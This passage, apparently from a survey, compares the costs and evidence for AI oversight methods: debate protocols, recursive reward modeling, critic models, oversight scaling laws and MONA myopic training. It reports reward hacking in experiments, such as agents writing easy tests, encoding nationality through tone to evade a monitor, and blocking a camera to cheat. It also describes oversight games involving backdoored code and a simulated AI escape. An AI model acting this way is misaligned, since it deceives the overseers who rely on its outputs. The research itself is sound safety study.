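Writing out the full argument takes about q^d steps. Each additional level multiplies the length of the full argument by q and the bound by slightly more than ρ², so the protocol can provably take less work only if ρ² is less than q. In a pure chain of "and" steps, where every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals q. The bound then grows as q^(2d+2), which is more than the square of the number of steps the protocol is supposed to avoid.

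Even for stable arguments, the factor 2^(3q) is a serious obstacle. It arises because Bob has to give a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims. In the drug example, ρ is 4, so there is no saving unless q is more than 16. With 18 studies, q × 2^(3q) alone is about 3 × 10^17.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes most of this burden. Alice states which subclaims are true. If Bob shows, by calculating ρ, that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

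Suppose a conclusion requires most of nine subclaims to be true, and Alice says that all nine are. If her conclusion is wrong, at least five of the subclaims are false, so a random pick finds a false one with a chance of at least 5/9. If she says that only six are true, two false ones among those six are enough to make her conclusion wrong, so the chance of picking a false one from the six can be as low as 1/3. If the conclusion requires all nine to be true, one false subclaim is enough, and the chance can be as low as 1/9. In general, the chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ per level, or 1/ρ^d over a debate with d levels, so it takes about ρ^d debates to have a good chance of catching a false answer.

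The table compares the two protocols for nine subclaims per level, six levels, a 1,000-bit question and ε = 0.01. Writing out the full argument would take 9^6 = 531,441 steps.

| What the conclusion requires | ρ | Prover-estimator debate: upper bound on model calls | Newer protocol: number of debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine subclaims true | 9 | 6 × 10^31 | 531,441 |
| Most true, and six are | 3 | 1 × 10^25 | 729 |
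| Most true, and all nine are | 1.8 | 1 × 10^22 | 34 |

These figures come from putting invented sizes into the papers' formulas, with any unstated constant factors set to 1. The prover-estimator column is an upper bound on the compute a sufficiently good Bob would need, and a trained network might need only a few calls per level. Still, the theorem doesn't establish that the method saves compute at any practical size. Even in the bottom row, the bound falls below the compute needed for the full argument only at 49 levels, when that argument would have about 6 × 10^46 steps.

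The newer protocol looks affordable for very stable arguments. In each debate, Alice answers 9 subclaims at each of 6 levels, so 34 debates take about 1,800 short answers and 34 human judgments. At a minute per judgment, human judges would cost $34 per training answer, so a developer would probably use a learned judge for most judgments. Running only one debate per answer would be cheaper, but it might catch a false answer only one time in 34, and the model would need to train on many more answers.

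### Arguments that depend on every step

Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is close to the best possible for a given way of dividing the question. Any protocol that can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts needs on the order of ρ^d verdicts, including the debaters' own predictions of what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate needs to put only one question to actual people, but its debaters still need time proportional to q^d. Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020 that judges could trust only arguments in which random checks would find a flaw, and Li and colleagues' proof largely confirms this for arguments divided in this way.

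A theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs offers a way around the problem in mathematics. It shows how to rewrite a proof so that any error affects much of the text, which lets a checker detect the error by reading three randomly chosen bits. The rewriting requires the exact code of the program that checks the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem fails when checking depends on answers from a source whose inner workings nobody can see, such as human judgment.

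For stable arguments, the developer may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed protocols in which a single model proves its answer to a weak verifier. One version needs on the order of 100 human judgments if the answer stays the same when up to 1% of the judgments behind it are wrong. These protocols avoid the assumption that two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, but they require the whole computation to be laid out in advance. The paper also cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-model protocol of this kind works for all computations, again because some answers depend on every judgment being correct.

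Legal contracts, the main example in the paper on doubly-efficient debate, show how restrictive the condition is. The paper points out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A contract is good only if every clause is, so it is structured as a chain of "and" steps.

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make many tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless raters, but a single bad clause can still change the verdict on a contract. With 100 clauses and three raters for each, it is enough to change two answers about the same clause. That is 0.7% of the 300 answers, compared with 1% when one person rates each clause.

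Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This would suit a scientific review that combines statistics with many studies, but it doesn't help much with a contract, where each clause needs human judgment and one mistake can be decisive.

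### Whether models can learn to debate this way

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but training still has to find them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. They found cases where opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters make only a fixed number of mistakes.

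Learners in this setting can also be very sensitive to wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which the best learner makes some fixed number of mistakes with a perfect judge, and at least roughly k times that number if the judge gets k verdicts wrong. If the fixed number is 10, then 100 wrong verdicts could cause about 1,000 wrong answers. In ordinary learning from labels, 100 wrong labels would cause not many more than 100 wrong answers over a long run. These are worst cases, but Recchia and colleagues found that human judges do make systematic errors.

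Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in an earlier version of prover-estimator debate, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models checked the final claims in place of people. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every training round to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover in every fifth round to increase its reward.

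Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much: the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters performed similarly poorly. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

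Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models converged to degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements suggest that the prover learned little. It hardly moved away from the original model, and they write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. The prover had at most 20 updates to learn from, because the main setup ran for at most 100 rounds and updated it only in every fifth.

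They also argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, but they list small models, shallow debates and little computing power among their limitations. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days. A model that can't divide a claim into relevant parts doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so its failure is weak evidence about models that can. The experiment does show that a reward with the right incentives in theory may give a weak model almost nothing to learn from.

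Guan and Hou also left obfuscation untested, because they did not include any arguments with deliberately hidden errors. They recommend making the judge's verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator on good subclaims, and adding hidden errors only once both models learn steadily. The newer protocol, from Li and colleagues, may be easier to train because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to keep adapting as she changes. Li and colleagues did not test their protocol on language models, but they point to DeepSeekMath-V2, in which one model criticizes a mathematical proof and another criticizes the criticism, as evidence that a similar kind of training works at scale.

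## Recursive reward modeling and the cost of its helper agents

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling as a way to extend ordinary reward modeling to tasks that people cannot evaluate alone. The method trains models to assist the person who judges, whereas debate rewards a second model for exposing mistakes.

One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would be slow and expensive, so training would go like this:

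1. People use ordinary reward modeling to train helper agents on narrower jobs, such as summarizing a plot, checking grammar, tracing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose.
2. The novelist agent writes a novel, and each helper reports on one aspect of it.
3. A person rates the novel with the help of these reports.
4. A reward model learns from many such ratings, and the novelist agent trains against it.
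5. The trained agents help people judge a still harder task, and the loop repeats.

The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, because judging a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. Asking for an explanation usually solves this. The helpers also have to evaluate every aspect of the work that matters. If none of them evaluates originality, for instance, the novelist agent isn't rewarded for it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list the aspects to check and another look for omissions.

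Programming may be becoming another exception. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Chinese Qwen models, argues that checking whether a coding agent's work matches the user's intent is now harder than producing the work. Helpers could still be useful if each part of the check is easier than writing the program, but together they might do more work than the agent they help to judge.

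### What each level of helpers costs

Customers use only the final agent, so the extra cost is all in training. Suppose that every task needs b helpers, that people need b more helpers to judge each of those, and so on for k levels. If every job has its own agent, the number of helpers is

b + b² + ... + bᵏ.

With four helpers per task and three levels, there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 helpers, plus the main agent. At the prices used earlier, training one agent on a million answers costs $20,000 in compute, and having people judge 1% of the answers costs $100,000. At $120,000 each, all 85 agents would cost $10.2 million.

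Consulting the helpers costs very little by comparison. A trained helper answers without calling helpers of its own, so each human judgment needs only four extra calls. If each report is as long as an answer, the calls for 10,000 judgments add $800. In the cost notation, they add f × b, here 0.04, to the compute multiplier m.

The total cost is much lower if helpers with simpler jobs cost less to train. Suppose each helper costs a tenth as much to train as the agent it helps to judge. Each level then costs 40% as much as the level above, and all 84 helpers together add 62% to the cost of the main agent. If each helper instead costs a quarter as much, every level costs as much as the main agent, and the total is four times the cost of the main agent alone.

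Leike and colleagues also suggest that the agents could share parameters, so that one model does every job. The amount of labor this saves depends on how well feedback on one job carries over to others. Sharing saves no labor if the model still needs a full set of feedback for every job, but if one set per level is enough, the developer needs four sets instead of 85.

| Arrangement | Models to train | Cost |
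|---|---|---|
| Main agent without helpers | 1 | $120,000 |
| Separate helpers, all equally expensive | 85 | $10.2 million |
| Separate helpers, each a tenth as expensive as the agent it helps to judge | 85 | $195,000 |
| One shared model, one set of answers and feedback per level | 1 | $480,000 |

People have to keep giving feedback while each agent trains. In early experiments that Leike and colleagues describe, agents learned to exploit reward models that no longer received new feedback.

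### How errors spread between levels

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. Suppose people misjudge 2% of the work even when their helpers make no mistakes, and each trained agent is wrong as often as the judgments it learned from. Suppose also that each task has four helpers and that half of any helper's mistakes mislead the person. If these errors are independent, the lowest-level helpers are wrong 2% of the time, those above them 6%, the next level 13%, and the main agent 25%.

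If people notice seven out of eight helper mistakes instead, the main agent's error rate stays below 4%. As long as error rates are small, their growth depends on the number of helpers multiplied by the share of helper mistakes that people miss. Errors grow quickly from level to level if this product is above 1 and level off if it is below 1. Adding a helper can therefore make judgments worse if people trust it too much. Leike and colleagues suggest using several agents for the same job, or training agents to look for each other's mistakes.

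### Summarizing books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested a simple form of the idea in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. People who judged a higher-level summary saw only the summaries it was made from, which served as the helpers' reports.

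This saved a lot of labor. People took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to write a summary, in total over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. In the time the project's 100,000 labels took, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

Using one model for all levels also worked better than using separate models for the first two levels. A model trained only on the opening part of each book, up to the second level, did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level, so people didn't have to give feedback on every kind of task. But these tasks were all summaries, and skills may carry over less well between tasks as different as checking grammar and judging a plot.

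Wu and colleagues also provide data on whether a model learns as much from judgments as from demonstrations, a question Hubinger had left open. Comparing two summaries of a passage took people 1.8 minutes, while reading a passage and writing a summary took about 6.5. A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons was significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. With half as much data, the two methods were about equal. On this task, feedback reduced h (the minutes per judgment) without raising N (the number of answers judged), although the model needed some demonstrations first.

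The finished summaries were much less impressive. Just over 5% of those from the best model scored 6 out of 7, and on average they were far worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the individual steps because errors accumulated. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. People at the next level could not correct this because they didn't see the original text. They also agreed less with each other when the summaries they received were incoherent.

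More training at the higher levels didn't solve the problem. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before, and the team couldn't determine why. The team also didn't train a model to summarize a book in one step, so the finished system still needed more than 220 calls per book.

### Critics that help human raters

A helper can also criticize a finished answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model to summarize some aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. Raters who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. Raters found deliberately planted flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

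Raters took slightly longer with help because they had more flaws to write down. In the cost notation, h stayed about the same and the eight critiques added a little compute, so the developer paid slightly more for better judgments. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models recognize flaws they don't explain, which people then can't check. The gap between recognizing and explaining flaws showed no clear improvement in larger models.

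OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model in its GPT-4 family. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then rank critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique had identified them. Collecting the data took several months.

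CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on each critique. At a dollar a minute, a human critique costs $50. CriticGPT searched through 28 samples to produce each critique. If each sample is 1,000 tokens long, a critique costs about six cents at the prices used earlier.

Training a specialized critic also seems to take much less compute than improving a general model enough to match it. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT. This is a rough extrapolation from smaller models, and it covers only the type of bug that CriticGPT had trained on.

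CriticGPT was also useful for other tasks. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it flagged a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a substantial problem. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% excludes answers in which CriticGPT flagged no problem.

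CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it found about as many bugs as it found alone, but reported fewer false ones. The contractors' time therefore mainly reduced false alarms, which matter if the ratings will be used to train another model.

McAleese and colleagues called this only the first step of recursive reward modeling and did not know when a second level would be worthwhile. They also did not test whether better ratings led to a better final model, because running the full training with and without critics was too expensive.

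### How many levels are worth having

A second level could consist of critiques of critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested up to three levels with 32 people. At the first level, a person read two answers to an exam question and judged which was right. At each higher level, a person also read two judgments from the level below. The researchers estimated that a first-level judgment took as much work as producing three answers, a second-level judgment as much as five, and a third-level judgment as much as seven.

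On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83%, 91% and then 94% with each added level. Taking the majority of seven separate answers, which required about as much work as the third level, gave 86%. So the extra levels were useful, but each improved accuracy by less than the one before. A judgment took about 15 minutes at every level.

The results were less consistent when AI models wrote the answers and the earlier critiques. The third level lowered people's accuracy in three of four tests and raised it in one. Each test had only 64 questions, so each change was a difference of one to five questions.

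Wen and colleagues also found that models from 2024 were poor at this kind of criticism. When both answers were wrong, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model found the correct answer only 1% of the time.

Training can improve such criticism. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score mathematical proofs and list their flaws. At first, the verifier could earn full reward for the right score even if it had invented the flaws. The team had experts rate some of the lists and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws were real. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the lists from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained equally accurate. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings.

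The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof writer. As the proofs became harder to judge, experts used several of the verifier's lists to find errors, much as Leike and colleagues had proposed. In the last two rounds, the models labeled new proofs without experts. With eight lists per proof and eight checks of each list, for example, labeling one proof would take up to 72 calls. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It also used a lot of compute at test time, starting each problem with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each.

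*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similar way to train verifiers, in which another model compares the verifiers' reports with expert annotations. Mathematics is a favorable case because experts usually agree on whether a step is valid.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculate the best number of levels of oversight when the stronger model tries to get past its overseer. They treat each level as a game and rate the players as in chess, where a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. If the overseer wins, the developer trusts the stronger model and uses it to oversee the next one. Adding levels narrows the rating gap between overseer and model at each step, but the overseers have to win every game.

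Suppose the final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the game gives overseers an advantage worth 400 points. With one level, oversight succeeds 9% of the time. With two, each overseer wins half its games, so both win 25% of the time. Four levels are best, with a 76% chance of success at each level and 33% overall. If overseers have no advantage, one level succeeds about 1% of the time, and extra levels lower that rate. Adding levels therefore helps only under an assumption like that of Leike and colleagues, that checking is easier than getting past a check.

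Engels and colleagues estimated the actual advantages by having language models play four games. They then calculated the chance of success with the best number of levels for a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
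| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The chances were even lower for larger gaps. Debate looks best mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, a second level helped only over a limited range of gaps.

These percentages are weak evidence about real training, because the researchers prompted the models to play their roles instead of training them, used simplified games and assumed that success at one level did not affect success at the next. They also left out the extra work of adding levels. In the 800-point example, going from two levels to four raises the chance of success from 25% to 33% but doubles the number of models that the developer has to train and check.

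### Reward models that reason before scoring

The quality of training also depends on the reward model, which scores most of the answers. An ordinary reward model only reads an answer and outputs a number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) says this takes considerably less computation than generating the answer.

Newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The one in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two answers to a question on criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness, and it can reason for longer about difficult cases. This written reasoning in effect serves as the report that a helper agent would otherwise provide.

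*Think Twice* (2025) reports that an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters took 0.015 seconds per judgment on two H100 chips, but the best ordinary model averaged only 78.8% accuracy. Adding a second round of reasoning, focused on particular points, improved judgments more than using a larger model to write one general critique.

According to *RM-R1* (2025), scoring a complex answer this way often takes about as long as writing it. A developer can score one batch while the model writes the next, so training takes hardly any longer, but this doesn't reduce the compute. If scoring and writing use similar hardware for similar lengths of time, m is about 2, which adds $20,000 per million answers in the running example. The developer would recover this cost if the better reward model let people judge 0.8% of the answers instead of 1%.

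The extra compute is most useful where no program can check the result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls this compute "supervision compute" and reports that reasoning and ordinary judges had substantially different effects when used to train models. Another option is to score every step of an answer, which can require several passes through the reward model. The evidence for scoring each step comes mainly from mathematics and code, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank this method against debate and recursive reward modeling for agents in real use.

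### Helpers that a developer would train anyway

A helper adds to the alignment tax only if the developer would not otherwise have trained it. Ordinary language models already summarize plots and correct grammar for customers. If a general model can already do the 64 simplest jobs in the example with 84 separate helpers, the total cost falls from $10.2 million to about $2.5 million.

An automated code reviewer is a good example of a helper with its own commercial value. In a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz (2025) of OpenAI reported that Codex, a model that also writes code, reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in the accompanying post that AI systems soon produce more code than people can review thoroughly.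 A company with that much code needs an automated reviewer whether or not it uses recursive reward modeling.

DeepSeek also had a reason unrelated to oversight for training its verifier, since better checking produced better proofs. Its final model both writes and reviews proofs, so the developer doesn't have to maintain a separate helper.

However, a commercially useful reviewer is not necessarily the best helper for training. Positive reactions show that developers like the reviews, but they don't measure how many serious bugs the reviewer missed. CriticGPT started from the same pretrained model as ChatGPT and became the better critic through months of specially collected feedback. A longer list of objections catches more bugs but contains more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data, and customers may well prefer a different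 one. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely too much on automated reviews and that models may learn to game them.

Leike and colleagues also wanted helper agents that interpret another agent's internal workings for the person judging it. Few customers need that service, so most of its cost would probably count as alignment tax.

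## Imitation and one-step approval: giving up training on outcomes

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling try to produce better judgments to train models on. A developer can also restrict what the training rewards. Imitation trains a model to produce what a person would have produced, while one-step approval rewards each action for how promising it looks to an overseer at the time. Neither method rewards the model for the later results of its actions.

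Giving up training on outcomes removes a motive for hidden long-range plans. If an agent's reward is the profit it makes over a month, deceiving its overseer in the first week may increase its profit in the fourth. An agent rewarded separately for each action has no such incentive. But it also loses a source of capability, because it can't discover by trial and error effective strategies that nobody would have recommended.

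### Predicting what people would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes getting useful work out of a model that only predicts. Unlike imitation inside amplification, this doesn't involve a person consulting the model during training. The prompt acts as a condition, so the model predicts what would follow if the prompt's text really existed. For example, a developer could give it a description of a researcher starting a project and ask for the researcher's report a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered by then.

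The case for competitiveness is that rivals have to pretrain their models too. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, pretraining took the vast majority of the compute, and they guessed that later training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. If so, a developer who relies on careful prompts would lose little. In the cost notation, N is zero if prompts are enough, so the scheme adds nothing to the cost of pretraining and saves the cost of the later stages. The developer can also fine-tune the model, as long as it still only predicts. If fine-tuning turns it into something else, the developer has to stop or change that training, which Hubinger and colleagues recognized could make the approach less competitive.

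Performance has a ceiling because the model should predict only people, perhaps people with better tools. A model that predicts another AI's output could reproduce that AI's harmful behavior. Hubinger and colleagues call the ceiling "max human", meaning whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. That is far more than one expert can do in an afternoon. They hoped that the first AI systems able to transform society would still be below this ceiling and could help align the stronger systems that came next.

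The practical ceiling may be lower, because the better the work a prompt specifies, the more likely the model is to predict text written by an AI. Suppose that AI systems write 1% of 100,000 documents, and that one in ten of their documents reaches the required quality, compared with one in a thousand of those written by people. There are then 100 good documents by AI systems and 99 by people, so if the prompt specifies only this quality, the model will predict AI-written text about half the time. Such predictions get harder to avoid as more of the text on the internet comes from AI.

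Imitation also has some smaller drawbacks. A model that predicts a human assistant will produce text claiming to be human, so the developer may need a second model to rewrite its answers. The model also uses some of its capacity to predict details like synonyms and formatting, though Hubinger and colleagues expected this to make little difference. They were more worried about imitating written reasoning, because people divide a problem into parts that are easy for people, and a model with different strengths may do better with a different division.

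### What training on results has added

Outcome-based reinforcement learning addresses this difficulty because it reinforces whatever way of reasoning leads the particular model being trained to correct answers. The effect of this training can be isolated in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a pretrained model that the company trained directly on outcomes without first fine-tuning it on examples. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This training took only a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining, so a stage's share of the compute is a poor guide to how much useful ability it adds.

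The result is still compatible with the guess that later training brings out existing abilities. A model can learn from a problem only if it already solves it occasionally. A developer who gives up outcome training could try to make up the difference with more attempts. If the pretrained model had a 15.6% chance on every problem, and a checker picked out the correct answers, eight attempts would solve about 74% of them. That is a tax of 700% by Leike's method of converting lost performance into compute. The tax is smaller when measured in tokens, because R1-Zero writes longer answers. However, problems differ in difficulty, so some would take far more than eight attempts, and many tasks have no checker.

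Later systems went further. For example, the proof writer that Shao and colleagues trained beat the best human score on the Putnam competition. This does not show that it exceeds the "max human" level, which is what a team of experts could do in several years. Putnam contestants are students who work alone for six hours.

The ceiling may therefore be high enough for many purposes. The case is weaker in assuming that prediction will remain the main source of capability. A company that stopped at prediction in 2026 would have to compete with the 71.0% model using something like the 15.6% model, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Imitation could still help with alignment research inside a company, where Leike thought a tenfold tax might be acceptable.

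### Judging the steps or the final answer

A developer who wants to improve on imitation without relying on final results can reward good steps. Early comparisons suggested that this need not make a model worse. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school word problems. The two methods produced similar numbers of correct answers. Feedback on final answers took less labeling, but some of the resulting correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. Correcting the reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. The team's best results reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

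Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step-by-step feedback in 2023, on harder competition problems. This feedback required much more labeling, because people judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, or about 11 steps per solution. A reward model trained on these labels then chose among 1,860 attempts at each problem and picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. But the reward models only selected among finished solutions, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model trains against such scores for a long time.

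Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for feedback on steps in areas where no outcomes are available to train on, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. Rivals cannot gain much from outcome-based training on these tasks either, so a developer that gives it up is at less of a disadvantage.

Scoring each step still rewards long-range planning if training adds up the scores over a whole task, because a model can use an early step to make later ones score better. One-step approval therefore also prevents later rewards from counting toward earlier steps.

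### How one-step approval works

Myopic training can apply to a whole episode, meaning one attempt at a task from start to finish, or to a single step. Under per-episode myopia, the model earns reward for everything in the current episode but nothing for what happens afterward. The mathematics training described earlier has this property, because success on one problem earns no reward on the next. Per-step myopia is stricter, because each action earns only its own reward, even if it makes the rest of the task go better.

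Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a per-step method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and training works like this:

1. The agent takes a step, such as writing tests for a program.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out.
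3. The training algorithm adds this approval to any reward the step earns immediately, and adjusts the agent using only that sum.
4. The agent takes the next step, whose reward has no effect on the credit for the previous one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training target for step i includes the rewards of all later steps:

rᵢ + γ × rᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rᵢ₊₂ + ...

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval, aᵢ:

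rᵢ + aᵢ

A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns a first step toward a distant goal only if the overseer can see why the step would help.

How much this restriction limits training depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. By that definition, a long written solution to one mathematics problem is a single step, and the checker's verdict is its immediate reward. MONA would therefore leave training like R1-Zero's largely unchanged. Ordinary preference training for chatbots, in which people rate single responses, is also close to one-step approval. The restriction starts to matter for agents that act, see what happens and act again, such as those that browse the web or work on a large program.

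Longer steps give up less performance, but they leave more room for harmful behavior within a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step short enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. For a system far beyond human ability, such steps may have to be very short.

### Three experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an agent can cheat by using one step to prepare for another. In each, ordinary training and MONA received the same feedback and differed only in whether rewards for later steps also counted toward earlier ones.

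In the programming experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were correct and valid, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The model was rewarded when its code passed its own tests. Because it was already good at such problems, the team told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

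The reward for the tests had a tenth the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and that the code then passes all the easy tests or 60% of the thorough ones. Over both steps, the agent earns 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 with easy tests and 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 with thorough ones, so ordinary training favors easy tests. With MONA, the agent earns 0.09 for the tests in either case, so it gains nothing by making them easy.

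In the second experiment, the model summarized invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one based on its own summary. The data were made deliberately unfair, so that nationality always predicted the right decision while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone instead. For a Welsh teacher it called the debt-to-income ratio very low, but for an English teacher with identical finances it warned of very little disposable income.

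The monitor had little effect on whether the model hid this information. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid it. The model probably already avoided the subject because of its earlier safety training.

Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in, so if it blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole for a total reward of 2.

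| Experiment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | High measured reward, but code that often failed independent tests | Lower measured reward, but better code |
| Loan applications | Near-perfect decisions that secretly used nationality | About 70% correct, roughly the most possible without nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Cheated 91.5% of the time and did the job properly 7.7% of the time | Never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time |

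The Camera Dropbox figures are for a neural network agent and come from the team's published data, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

MONA always reduced measured reward, but its effect on real performance varied. The programming agent performed better with MONA, because the reward it lost had come from easy tests. The loan agent's accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, which a bank that looked only at repayments would consider a real loss.

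These experiments give little evidence about the tax on ordinary work, because the team chose the environments for their opportunities to cheat. In comments on the post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, a reader asked for tests on tasks without such opportunities. A team member replied that they had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The core team had since moved on to other projects.

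MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In some programming runs, the agent wrote code that listed the expected answer to every test. The team discouraged this by penalizing long programs. The agent also still benefits from making a step look better than it is. MONA removes the reward for long-range plans, but a model may still make them, so developers have to check separately whether it thinks only one step ahead.

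### The overseer's foresight sets the ceiling

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can in principle find the best possible strategy, provided the approval of each step equals the total future reward that a perfect agent would go on to earn. An overseer who could estimate that correctly would already know how good every position is, so the result mainly shows that the method itself doesn't cap performance.

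A second proof assumes a more ordinary expert, whose approval of a step equals the reward they would expect to earn by finishing the task from there. The trained agent then does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert would usually take step A, but would have a 60% chance of finishing the task after A and a 70% chance after B. Imitation trains the agent to choose A, while MONA trains it to choose B. The agent can therefore outperform the expert whose judgment trained it, as long as evaluating steps is easier than choosing them.

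In the same example, suppose a third step, C, would lead to success 95% of the time if the agent followed it with a move that the expert would never consider. The expert, who imagines finishing the task in the usual way, gives C a 30% chance, so MONA trains the agent to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues mention the 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find such a move because the rules of Go determine who wins, but an overseer who judged it in advance would probably have rejected it.

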